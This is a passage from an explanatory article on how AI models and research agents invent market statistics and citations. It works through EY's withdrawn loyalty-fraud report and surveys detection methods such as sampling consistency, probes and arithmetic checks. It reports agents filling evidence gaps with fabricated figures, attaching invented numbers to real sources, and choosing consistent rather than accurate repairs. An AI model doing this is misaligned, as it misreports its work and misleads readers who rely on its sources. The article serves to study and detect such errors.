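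More research made this problem worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only clicked on the links would not have noticed the problem.

The percentages depend on the method. Onweller and colleagues' software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so it probably counted some sentences that the citation was not meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much higher rates of support from another benchmark, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

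In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such errors in 100 runs of each of two agents, using GPT-5 as the judge. One agent filled gaps in its evidence with unsupported content in 25 runs, and the other did so in 80. This commonly happened when the task required a complex structure and the agent lacked the information to complete it. The agents also overlooked conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on one source, in 10 and 23 runs respectively.

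Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) ran the test closest to market analysis in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. They gave three agents 70 management-consulting tasks, each with a few files containing realistic traps, such as tables with inconsistent units, footnotes that contradicted the text, and missing values that an agent might fill with a plausible default. Former consultants graded the reports, and only 13 to 16% met the standard for acceptance, which also covered reasoning and presentation. Claude Opus 4.6 got the lowest possible score for data integrity on 22 of the 70 tasks, and the paper lists data fabrication as one of the model's main failures, even though the model had the right files.

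### Real citations and remembered numbers in one report

Retrieval errors and closed-book inventions can occur in the same report, and even in the same sentence. For example, a report on beehives might correctly cite Global Info Research for $137 million in 2024. It might then give North America 38% of sales without a citation, and forecast $900 million for 2032 with a link to the same Global Info Research page, which doesn't contain that figure. If the model made up both numbers, the 38% is a closed-book invention, even though the model had searched. The $900 million is also an invention, but its false citation adds a retrieval error. Replacing the link would not fix the forecast, because no page contains it.

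The distinction therefore applies to individual numbers but not to whole reports. Hirsch and colleagues applied it sentence by sentence to three leading open-source research systems, using logs of what each part of a system had read and written. They measured *citation recall*, the share of sentences needing a citation that were supported by their cited sources, then classified the failures.

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
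|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, repeatedly attached precise, made-up statistics to real sources that didn't contain them. MS-Agent also had low citation recall, but most of its errors were missing or faulty citations, including some that pointed to its internal notes instead of web pages. A low citation score therefore doesn't measure how many statistics a system invented.

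Without a system's logs, a reader can easily mistake a badly cited number for an invented one. In one example, a system cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion investment in AI and added that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage looks invented because it isn't in the press release. The logs showed that it came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article, which the system had read but not cited. Correcting the citation is enough to fix this kind of error, but an invented number has to be removed unless someone finds real data for it.

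Hirsch and colleagues also told AI-Q not to use information without a citation. Its citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 tasks, but the standard errors were three to four points, so chance may explain part of the gain. Their analysis left out tables, where the regional and yearly figures in a market analysis often appear.

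## The $200 billion loyalty market in an EY report

Readers of a published report rarely have logs like the ones Hirsch and colleagues used, so to trace a doubtful number they have to follow the citations and search for earlier versions. This is partly possible for EY's *Points of Attack* (2025), a 44-page report on the theft of loyalty points such as airline miles and supermarket rewards. EY (Ernst & Young) is one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. According to BIIA's *EY removes loyalty rewards study after AI hallucinations found*, a reposted news story, EY's consultants in Canada used the report to market their cyber security business.

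In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, tried to trace every citation in the report. It published its findings on 14 May 2026 and classed 16 of the 27 references as hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). EY then withdrew the report.

### One figure for two quantities

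On page 4, EY puts the "global value of loyalty points" above $200 billion and adds that 30–50% of these points go unused. On page 10, it gives over $200 billion as the value of unredeemed points alone. It also repeats the 30–50% figure there, crediting the consulting firm McKinsey and Bond Brand Loyalty, but cites no publication by title.

If page 4 refers to all the points that companies have issued, as GPTZero assumes, the two pages contradict each other. The total follows from the unredeemed value and the unused share:

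total value = unredeemed value ÷ unused share

If half of all points go unused, $200 billion in unredeemed points implies a total of $400 billion. If 30% go unused, the total is about $667 billion. At the same rates, a total of $200 billion would leave only $60–100 billion unredeemed.

More charitably, the "global value of loyalty points" could mean the points now in customers' accounts, all of which are unredeemed because a point disappears when a customer redeems it. The 30–50% would then be the share that nobody will ever redeem. On the report's web page, *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards* (Regen, Handa and Galletto) comes close to this reading, citing more than $200 billion in unredeemed value, with 30–50% of "these points" going unused. But the report's own list of sources has one entry for a $200 billion "loyalty economy" and another for $200 billion in unredeemed rewards. Readers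 can't tell from either entry which quantity EY meant.

### A dead link and a missing report

The entry for the loyalty economy cites a Forbes article called "The $200 Billion Loyalty Economy". The web address contains columnist Blake Morgan's name and the date 18 October 2023. GPTZero found that the link was broken and that none of Morgan's Forbes articles had a matching title. It did find a 2020 Forbes article containing the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy", so the citation may be a distorted version of a real one, with an invented title, date and address.

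For unredeemed rewards, EY cites McKinsey's 2022 "Loyalty Economics Report" but links only to McKinsey's home page. GPTZero concluded that no such report exists. It traced the citation to a blog post on the website of Financial IT, a British magazine about financial technology. The post lists the same McKinsey report among its sources and claims that "more than $200 billion in points sit idle each year". That is a yearly amount, whereas EY gives the value of all unredeemed points in circulation, so if EY copied the number from the post, it changed what the number measures.

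Copying is the most likely explanation, because the publisher, title and year all match. The title is generic enough that two models could have invented the same reference independently, but the models in Topaz and colleagues' test rarely repeated a published fabrication. The dates leave some doubt about who copied from whom. GPTZero says the post appeared six months before EY's report and dates the report to late 2025, but the report itself is dated 14 July 2025. If GPTZero counted back from late 2025, the post is about as old as the finished report, and both may have taken the reference from an earlier source.

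A year earlier, EY Canada's *Unmasking loyalty scheme fraud* (2024) handled a market figure much better. It includes a chart of the "loyalty management" market, which is forecast to grow from $5.57 billion in 2022 to $24.44 billion in 2029, or 23.5% a year. The references list the data company Statista and the page's author, date and address. The forecast could still be wrong, but readers can look it up and dispute it. "Loyalty management" presumably means the software and services that companies buy to run their programmes, so the lower figure doesn't contradict the $200 billion.

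### Older versions of the number

The $200 billion figure appeared years before EY's report. PCBB's *Adapting Loyalty Programs in a Shifting Customer Landscape* (2022), an article for community banks, valued the loyalty market at around $200 billion five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An article by Future Nexus uses the same number for points instead of dollars, with companies awarding 200 billion points a year and half going unredeemed. At one cent a point, all 200 billion would be worth only $2 billion.

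*Loyalty Fraud*, a 2017 article by Hurdelbrink, cites a 2015 RFi Group publication for an estimate of similar size, $238 billion in rewards that consumers had never redeemed.

Nothing shows that EY used any of these texts, and they don't establish what the loyalty market is worth. But they make it unlikely that a model invented the number in 2025. A model could have learned from such texts that "$200 billion" often appears near "loyalty", and then used the figure for whatever quantity it was writing about.

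### The 72% and the 89%

EY also gives two versions of a claim about how common loyalty fraud is. On page 6, it says that 72% of loyalty programmes have reported theft or fraud, and cites Paystone, a Canadian payment processor. On page 11, it applies the 72% to programme operators and cites Forter, which sells fraud prevention. Paystone's *3 Types of Loyalty Fraud and How to Prevent Them* contains almost the same sentence as page 6 but gives no source.

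GPTZero found the statistic on both companies' pages and thinks it came from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Hurdelbrink's article from that year contains a similar claim, that three in four managers of loyalty programmes had experienced fraud. The article cites an Ipsos survey of consumers but gives no source for the claim about managers. Also, 72% of managers is not the same as 72% of programmes, because one programme can have several managers.

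The source of the 89% figure is much clearer. Forter's *Seventh Edition Fraud Attack Index* reports an 89% increase in loyalty fraud over the previous year. Retail Customer Experience's *Loyalty programs a big target for hackers* (2019) gives the period as the second quarter of 2018 to the second quarter of 2019. Page 11 of the EY report, which gives an 89% increase between 2018 and 2019, is therefore about right. Page 6, however, gives the increase as 89% "since 2019". That wording starts the period roughly when Forter's measurement ended, and readers in 2025 would assume that the increase covers the following six years.

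EY also puts fraudulent redemptions in the US at $3.1 billion on page 6, crediting the Loyalty Security Association, and at $1 billion a year on page 11, crediting Forter. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, since two organisations can easily arrive at different estimates, as the market research firms did for beekeeping equipment. But EY doesn't mention the difference, and its list of sources includes neither organisation.

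### Where each figure probably came from

None of the figures below looks calculated. The evidence that someone recalled, copied or invented them varies in strength.

| Claim in EY's report | Earlier trace | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| All loyalty points are worth over $200 billion | Forbes article from 2020, PCBB article from 2022 | Copied or recalled, with an invented citation |
| Unredeemed points are worth over $200 billion | Financial IT post | Copied, along with a citation to a report that doesn't exist |
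| 72% of programmes have reported fraud | Paystone post | Copied |
| Loyalty fraud has risen 89% since 2019 | Forter's index | Copied or recalled, with the wrong period |
| Detecting loyalty fraud takes 150 to 180 days | EY names no source | Unknown, possibly invented |

GPTZero lists "fake statistics" among the report's faults, but most of these numbers predate the report. The references are the clearest inventions. EY copied the value of unredeemed points from a Financial IT post, but the figure would still be fabricated if the post's writer, whether a person or a model, made it up.

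The report's case studies give specific losses but don't name the companies, so readers can't trace the figures. In 2023, for example, staff who altered customers' balances supposedly caused losses of $500,000 at a Canadian pharmacy chain and over $500,000 at an Asia-Pacific grocery retailer. Both cases may be real and the similar amounts a coincidence.

### Which tools EY used

EY has not published the prompts or tools behind the report, so nobody outside the firm can establish whether a model wrote it from memory, without access to sources. A model with web search could instead have found the Financial IT post and copied the number and the citation, which would be a retrieval error. Or a person could have collected the statistics and asked a model to write the text around them.

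GPTZero describes eight of the report's faulty references in detail, and five of them have dead links. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots with search rarely invent web addresses, so this many dead links suggest that a model wrote some of the references without opening the pages. The evidence is not conclusive, because publishers also delete pages. GPTZero allows for this possibility with an article on the news site BleepingComputer.

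### What readers can check for themselves

GPTZero used its own product, Hallucination Check, to find the suspicious references, and a member of its team verified the results by hand. Its investigation ends with an invitation to try the product, so the company had a commercial reason to find errors. But anyone with a copy of the EY report can check these findings without trusting GPTZero, by opening the links, searching for the McKinsey report and comparing page 4 with page 10.

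Readers have to trust GPTZero's estimate that AI wrote 72% of the report's text, because they can't repeat the measurement by hand. (The match with the 72% of loyalty programmes is a coincidence.) According to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, the estimate was in the subject line of a news release from a communications firm working for GPTZero. Readers can't judge how much weight it deserves without knowing how often the detector misjudges consulting prose. Even if the estimate were accurate, it wouldn't show where the statistics came from, because a model may have rewritten sentences containing numbers that a person had supplied.

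Some press coverage added errors or confusion. Consulting.ca turned the $200 billion in unredeemed rewards into $200 million. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that more than 70% of the 27 citations were made up or incorrect, although 16 of 27 is 59%. The higher share may include citations that GPTZero considered wrong but not hallucinated, or the magazine may have confused the citation figure with the estimate for AI-written text.

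EY said that it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication" and that the report was not connected to any client work. It added that EY Canada takes the accuracy of its content seriously and that the organisation is committed to using AI responsibly. In the statements that BIIA reposted, EY did not say whether its staff had used AI to write the report.

### From the report into AI answers

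By the time EY withdrew the report, others had already used it. GPTZero found a reference to it in a Canberra Times article that more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried. It also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search engine, were repeating claims from the report, and all three cited EY when asked for the average time to detect loyalty fraud.

EY's own answer to that question is 150 to 180 days, but it gives no source. GPTZero doesn't show that this is false, and it may be roughly right. But an assistant that cites EY for the figure makes it look sourced. A user who clicks on the link will find the number on the page, and won't notice that it has no source unless they look for one.

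This example covers one question and three products, so it shows that such repetition happens but not how often. GPTZero argues that AI research tools are more easily misled than people because they choose sources by different signals, but doesn't test this. Pradhan and Goley's experiment with impossible statistics gives the concern some support. Taking the report down doesn't remove its figures from the newspaper articles, saved copies or any training data that already includes them. A later model could then reproduce the figure of 150 to 180 days from parametric memory, without a link to EY.

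### Reports by other consulting firms

Similar cases at other large firms in 2025 and 2026 mostly involved citations and case studies, so not all of them count as fabricated statistics. KPMG withdrew a report on AI after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its descriptions of how they use AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Accenture is accused of publishing up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*). The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) concerns reports meant to win consulting work in the Middle East, but the word "hallucinations" doesn't establish that any of the errors were invented numbers. Deloitte's Australian firm partially refunded the government for a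 $290,000 report that contained non-existent references and a made-up quote from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The closest case to invented statistics is a healthcare report that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, it used made-up academic papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness, which normally rest on numbers. However, the known errors are in the citations, and Deloitte stood by its recommendations, saying that it had used AI only to support a small number of them.

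## Checks that need no outside source

A reader could spot the conflict between EY's two uses of $200 billion from the report's text alone. Other checks also need access to the model that wrote the text, to question it again or measure its confidence.

### Redoing the sums

Arithmetic checks need only the report and a calculator. A market of $4.2 billion that grows 14.3% a year for seven years reaches 4.2 × 1.143⁷ = $10.7 billion, so the invented beehive sentence passes. If the sentence gave the growth rate as 18%, it would fail, because the final value would be $13.4 billion instead of $10.7 billion.

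The check has to allow for rounding. A printed $4.2 billion can represent anything from $4.15 billion to $4.25 billion, and $10.7 billion has a similar margin, so any growth rate from 14.0% to 14.6% fits. A rate outside that range may still have an innocent explanation. For example, a rate of 12.4% would suggest the writer counted eight years instead of seven.

Units and quantities can also contradict each other. Suppose a report gives the number of hives worldwide as 100 million and the price of a sensor as $200. Annual sales of $4.2 billion would then mean 21 million sensors sold, which would contradict a claim that only 1% of hives have one. Regional shares should add up to 100%. Rounding can make four shares total 99% or 101%, but not 105%. And a segment, such as hive sensors in Europe, can't be larger than the world market that contains it.

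*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) describes software that collects food data from GPT-5-mini and runs similar checks on it. The software flags a food with more saturated fat than total fat, or with ingredients that add up to more than its weight. Conventional databases can fail such checks too, and the paper cites a Spanish one with entries that listed more than 100 grams of fatty acids per 100 grams of food. A failed check therefore shows that the data contain an error, but not that a model invented a figure.

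Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that figures are accurate, because a model can easily make invented numbers agree. When Izzard and colleagues asked models to repair contradictory figures, the models tended to choose values that added up rather than accurate ones. A user who complains that a forecast doesn't match its growth rate may therefore get back a consistent report that contains a new invented number.

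Automatic corrections have the same weakness. If a total is 100 and its two parts are 60 each, the nutrition software raises the total and lowers the parts by the same percentage, to about 109 and 54.5. It does this only for adjustments of up to 15%, and searches the web for evidence when a larger one is needed. Applied to a market and its segments, this method would produce figures that add up but that nobody estimated.

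### Asking a model to find the error

A user could also give the report to a model and ask it to look for inconsistencies. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested how well this works on the financial statements of 43 large US companies. Panda changed one number at a time, usually by 0.5% to 20%, and gave the models a checklist of accounting relationships to verify. The main comparison used 43 unaltered sets of statements and 62 with an error, and also included a simple program that checks 15 fixed relationships.

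| Checker | Errors caught | Unaltered statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered statements, so their warnings were almost useless. Their arithmetic was usually sound. Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless differences. For example, the model added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the statement because it gave current assets as $35.0 billion. The difference came from items that the shortened statement left out. Panda acknowledges that the checklist may have encouraged this mistake. A model could easily make the same mistake with a market table that lists four countries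 under a worldwide total.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended on the altered numbers being unrounded. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms.

On the full set of 1,942 errors, the 15 rules caught 53% and raised no false alarms. A version with 30 rules caught every error but also flagged every unaltered statement, because some of the added rules relied on items that the statements left out. The models are no longer the newest. The errors were changes to real accounts, and a completely invented set would pass if it balanced.

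### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing may give a different answer next time. To test this, a user can turn web search off and ask for the size of the sensor-beehive market in several fresh sessions, because a model may repeat an earlier answer from the same session. Answers of $1.8, $3.5, $4.2, $6.9 and $11 billion would signal guessing. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA is a minimal version of this method.

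The method became popular through SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023. It samples more answers to the same request and measures how much they contradict the original. A common version uses ten extra answers and a separate language model trained to recognise contradictions.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and their co-authors developed, groups the answers by meaning, so that "the market is worth $4.2 billion" and "annual sales come to $4.2bn" count as the same answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the formula as

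SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all five answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If each has a different meaning, it is ln 5, or about 1.6.

Numbers fit this scheme badly. $4.2 billion and $4.3 billion are different answers, but for a market size they nearly agree. "$4.2 million" and "$4.2 billion" have almost the same wording but differ by a factor of a thousand. A check on numbers therefore needs a tolerance, such as the one Izzard and colleagues use. They take the median of the answers and then the median distance from it, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. Their confidence score is

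C = 1 / (1 + 1.4826 × MAD ÷ median)

where the constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. For the five beehive answers, the median is 4.2. The distances from it are 2.4, 0.7, 0, 2.7 and 6.8, so the MAD is 2.4 and the score is 0.54. The software accepts a value only at 0.90 or above. Answers of $4.0, $4.1, $4.2, $4.3 and $4.5 billion would score 0.97 and pass.

Izzard and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for thousands of nutrient amounts, 50 times each. Only 52% of the amounts met the 0.90 threshold after all 50 answers. Small samples were sometimes misleading, since 21% of the values the software would have accepted within 20 answers no longer met the threshold after 50. This share was 44% for food prices, which were the closest to market data, but they asked about only 30 foods.

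Taking the median of repeated answers also did little to make the numbers accurate. A single answer about a nutrient was typically off by 38%, and the median by 32%. The error fell to 10% only when the full system added consistency checks and web searches.

The model's refusals to answer are also informative. It declined 47% of the time for nutrients in uncommon foods and 17% of the time for staples. If a chatbot gives a market size in two sessions but declines to give one in three others, the two figures deserve little trust.

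### How well repeated sampling works

Most studies report a detector's *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested 13 detection methods on seven sets of questions, three of which were about finance or financial regulation. One set had 200 finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience. Semantic entropy scored 0.51 on GPT-5.4's answers to these questions, which is no better than chance.

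The method of grouping answers may be partly to blame. In a set of questions about invented financial summaries, 99% of the false answers came from questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group, which makes the entropy zero. The software grouped answers by the overall similarity of their text, which a wrong digit hardly changes. For GPT-5.4, a version that measured degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups raised the score on this set from 0.49 to 0.75. It did not help with GPT-4.1-mini, scoring only 0.47.

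Comparing repeated answers is also harder with long texts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.81 on short trivia answers from Llama-3.3-70B but 0.71 on long ones. Two versions of a market report may cover different segments, so many figures would appear in only one of them. A user can ask about each figure separately, but a model that invents a figure to complete a report might decline to answer a direct question about it.

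More answers don't always help. In *HalluCounter*, Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on how well a model's answers agreed with each other and with the question. The classifier did about as well with three answers as with ten. The paper's "over 90% average confidence" measures how often the classifier's verdicts on individual answers match its overall verdict, not how accurate they are. On quiz answers from the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the confidence was 92% while the AUROC was 0.78.

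Variation can also have a legitimate cause. Pawar and colleagues ask how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and accept 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Similarly, a model that had learned two firms' different values for beekeeping equipment might give one in the first session and the other in the next, and both would have a source.

### False answers that never change

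Repeated sampling misses an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each question three times. One model answered all three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. By contrast, the question of who composed the music for *The Mission* got three different wrong answers, "various", James Horner and The Doors. The correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

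At least two of a model's three answers agreed on 16% to 77% of the questions it always got wrong, depending on the model and the question set. Measuring disagreement between answers detected these repeated errors no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that varied. Darshan and colleagues point out that this gap is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they compared the wording or meaning of whole responses instead, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29.

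*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, counting an error as stable only if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying ones. In two families of models, the larger models made far fewer varying errors than the smaller ones but about as many stable errors. If this also holds for today's leading models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

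If a model gives $4.2 billion each time it is asked, it may have learned the figure from a web page, blended several figures or invented one. The answers would look the same in all three cases.

Asking a different model helps somewhat. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. If a second company's chatbot gives $900 million instead of $4.2 billion, at least one figure is wrong or the two figures refer to differently defined markets. If the chatbots agree, both may have been trained on the same vendor's number.

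### Token probabilities

Some APIs report the probability that the model gave to each *token*, or text fragment, it wrote. A low probability for the "4" in "$4.2 billion" means the model could easily have written something else. This check can work on a single answer, but most chatbot users can't see the probabilities, and some APIs limit what they show. GPT-5.4's API gave Pawar and colleagues only one candidate per token, so they couldn't see which other digits the model might have written.

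They could still measure how much the model's average token probability varied across ten answers. On the finance questions from AA-Omniscience, this scored 0.72, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy. Token probabilities were also less reliable on stable errors in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where they scored 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on errors that varied.

Market projections have a further weakness that none of these studies tested. Once the model has written $4.2 billion, 14.3% and 2032, $10.7 billion follows by arithmetic, so the model may give that figure a high probability even though it guessed the inputs. It will probably also give a high probability to any figure it repeats from an earlier page. The first appearance of an invented number is therefore the most useful one to check.

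### Stated confidence

Any user can ask a model how sure it is, or ask for a range instead of a single number. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested such ranges on estimation questions, like how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models answered in powers of ten and gave ranges meant to contain the truth 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it about 65% of the time.

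Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges contained it 64% of the time. The models tested were small and are now old, but their task was much like estimating a market from the number of hives and the price of a sensor, as an analyst might.

A firm can correct a model's ranges using questions whose answers are known. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answers fell outside a model's ranges, then widened its later ranges enough to contain the true answer at the intended rate. The method worked, but it assumes the new questions resemble the old ones. A firm could calibrate a model on well-documented markets and still get ranges that are too narrow for the market for sensor-equipped beehives.

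A yes-or-no version asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as a confidence score. Tan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75 for this method on stable errors, better than semantic entropy but far from reliable.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Using one requires access to the activations, so anyone can probe a model with downloadable weights, but only the developer can probe a closed model such as ChatGPT.

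Obeso and colleagues trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 used web search to label each item in the training texts as supported or not. The probes then learned to predict those labels from the writing model's activations, and could flag an item as the model wrote it. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

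At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, the probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones. If it worked equally well on a market report with 80 sourced figures and 20 invented ones, it would catch about 14 of the invented figures and wrongly flag 8 of the sourced ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. The labelling system was also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

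A probe built on one model also worked nearly as well on text from another. An analyst could therefore run a closed chatbot's report through an open model that has a probe attached. But the study didn't test market figures, and its probes are less suited to catching false connections between real items, such as giving the size of the drone market as the size of the beehive market.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is less encouraging about probes. It found that four of six common test sets included both the correct and the false answer in the text given to the model. On one of these sets, a program that only compared wording, without access to the model, scored 0.98. The paper then compared 22 detectors on the two sets in which models had written their answers freely. On one, only two probes trained on labelled examples did consistently well, scoring about 0.91. On the other, which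 tests whether answers match supplied documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that a simple probe's score fell similarly, from 0.94 on prepared pairs of true and false answers to 0.48 on text that models had generated. Obeso and colleagues trained and tested their probes on generated text, which may explain their better results.

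Probes can also measure how uncertain a model is about a number before it writes the first digit. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. Their probes predicted the next number to the nearest power of ten with over 90% accuracy, and closely tracked how widely the 100 samples varied. If this also works for remembered facts, which the study didn't test, a developer could get much of the information that repeated sampling provides without having to sample repeatedly. The probe would still miss a false figure that the model gives every time, because the answers wouldn't vary.

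### Digit frequencies

Auditors sometimes look for invented data by comparing its first digits with Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1. The test requires only the numbers themselves, but it requires many of them. A single figure of $4.2 billion can't be judged this way, because about one genuine figure in ten begins with 4. With five genuine figures, there is about a 17% chance that none begins with 1. Even among 100 genuine figures, the share beginning with 1 could easily range from 21% to 39%.

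Benford's law is unsuitable for most of the numbers in a market report, which may contain 100 of them. The law works best for quantities that range over several powers of ten, but years in a forecast all begin with 2, and growth rates mostly fall within a narrow range. Many of the remaining figures depend on each other, such as a 2032 forecast calculated from the 2025 value, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent figures.

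Invented figures may also pass, because models like those Shao and colleagues tested tend to produce low digits. Of the five guesses from $1.8 billion to $11 billion, two begin with 1.

Human fraudsters can deliberately imitate the pattern. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) develops tests for customs declarations by traders who adjust their false figures to fit Benford's law. The tests are meant to show where closer inspection is needed, not to identify fabrication with certainty. They analyse collections of trade records far larger than the set of usable figures in one market report.

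### Doubtful figures can have sources

A failed sum shows that at least one number or label is wrong, and answers that vary between sessions suggest that the model was unsure. Neither result shows that a figure was fabricated, and passing both checks doesn't show that it has a source. EY's two uses of $200 billion conflict, yet other publications had printed that figure years earlier. The beehive sentence has no source, but its arithmetic is correct and its digits are unremarkable. If a model gave the same three numbers in every session, repeated sampling would not detect the fabrication either.

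## Tracing numbers to sources, and software that requires a source

To find out whether anyone ever estimated the sensor-beehive market at $4.2 billion, a reader has to try to trace the figure back to a source document or dataset. Software can now do parts of this work. Some newer systems start from the data instead, and print a number or mark it as verified only if it matches a stored value.

### How to trace a figure

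1. List every numerical claim in the text, including growth rates and forecasts.
2. For each claim, write down the market, the place, the year, the unit and whoever the text credits with the figure.
3. Look for a citation. If there is none, search for the figure together with the name of the market.
4. Open the source and find the number.
5. Compare every field from step 2 with the source, as well as the digits.
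6. If the source took the number from somewhere else, go back to step 4 with the earlier source. Stop at whoever collected the data or made the estimate.

The invented beehive sentence contains three claims.

| Claim | Market | Place | Year | Unit | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $4.2 billion | Sensor-equipped beehives | Not given | 2025 | Probably US dollars of yearly sales | Nobody |
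| Will reach $10.7 billion | Same | Not given | 2032 | Same, with or without inflation | Nobody |
| Growing 14.3% a year | Same | Not given | 2025 to 2032 | Percent per year | Nobody |

The claim has no citation, so the reader has to search for a source. The search would turn up $155.78 million for smart beehive monitoring in 2024, $561 million for solar-powered smart beehives in 2025 and $2.17 billion for all beekeeping equipment in 2024. None of these matches the claimed value, and each covers a different market. The closest growth rate is Lucintel's 14.1%, but that is for 2025 to 2031. A reader who accepted it as close enough would be crediting Lucintel with a rate it didn't publish.

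In step 5, matching the digits is easier than checking what the number describes. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on 540 questions, to be answered from documents that companies and investment managers had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It checked separately whether each number matched the cited filing and whether the answer described that number correctly. One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in a filing but is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

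Such errors, in which a correctly copied number describes the wrong thing, made up 82% of the failing claims for Claude Opus 5.5, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The scoring rules also put correct arithmetic with a wrong result in this category. Without those cases, the shares are between 54% and 72%. Someone who searches a page for "4.2 billion" and stops at the first match could make the same mistake, for example if the page gives that value for all farm sensors.

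### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What the reader found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source gives the same number for the same market, place, year and unit | A report cites Global Info Research for $137 million in hive monitoring services in 2024 |
| Contradicted | The source gives a different number for the same quantity | The report puts that firm's growth rate at 12.3%, but its page gives 4.4% |
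| Cited source does not say it | The source exists but doesn't contain the claim | The report cites the same page for a $900 million forecast that isn't there |
| Cited source does not exist | Nobody published the cited document | EY's reference to a McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report" |
| Nothing found | The text cites nothing, and a search finds no match | The beehive sentence |

A contradiction is clearest when the report names its source. For example, readers can confirm on Global Info Research's page whether the firm published a growth rate credited to it. Without a named source, a different figure on one vendor's page shows only that two estimates disagree, which is common among vendors.

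A citation to a document that doesn't exist is strong evidence that a person or a model made up the reference. The number may still be real, as the older versions of EY's $200 billion figure suggest, so the reader can drop the citation and search for the number itself.

### When a search finds nothing

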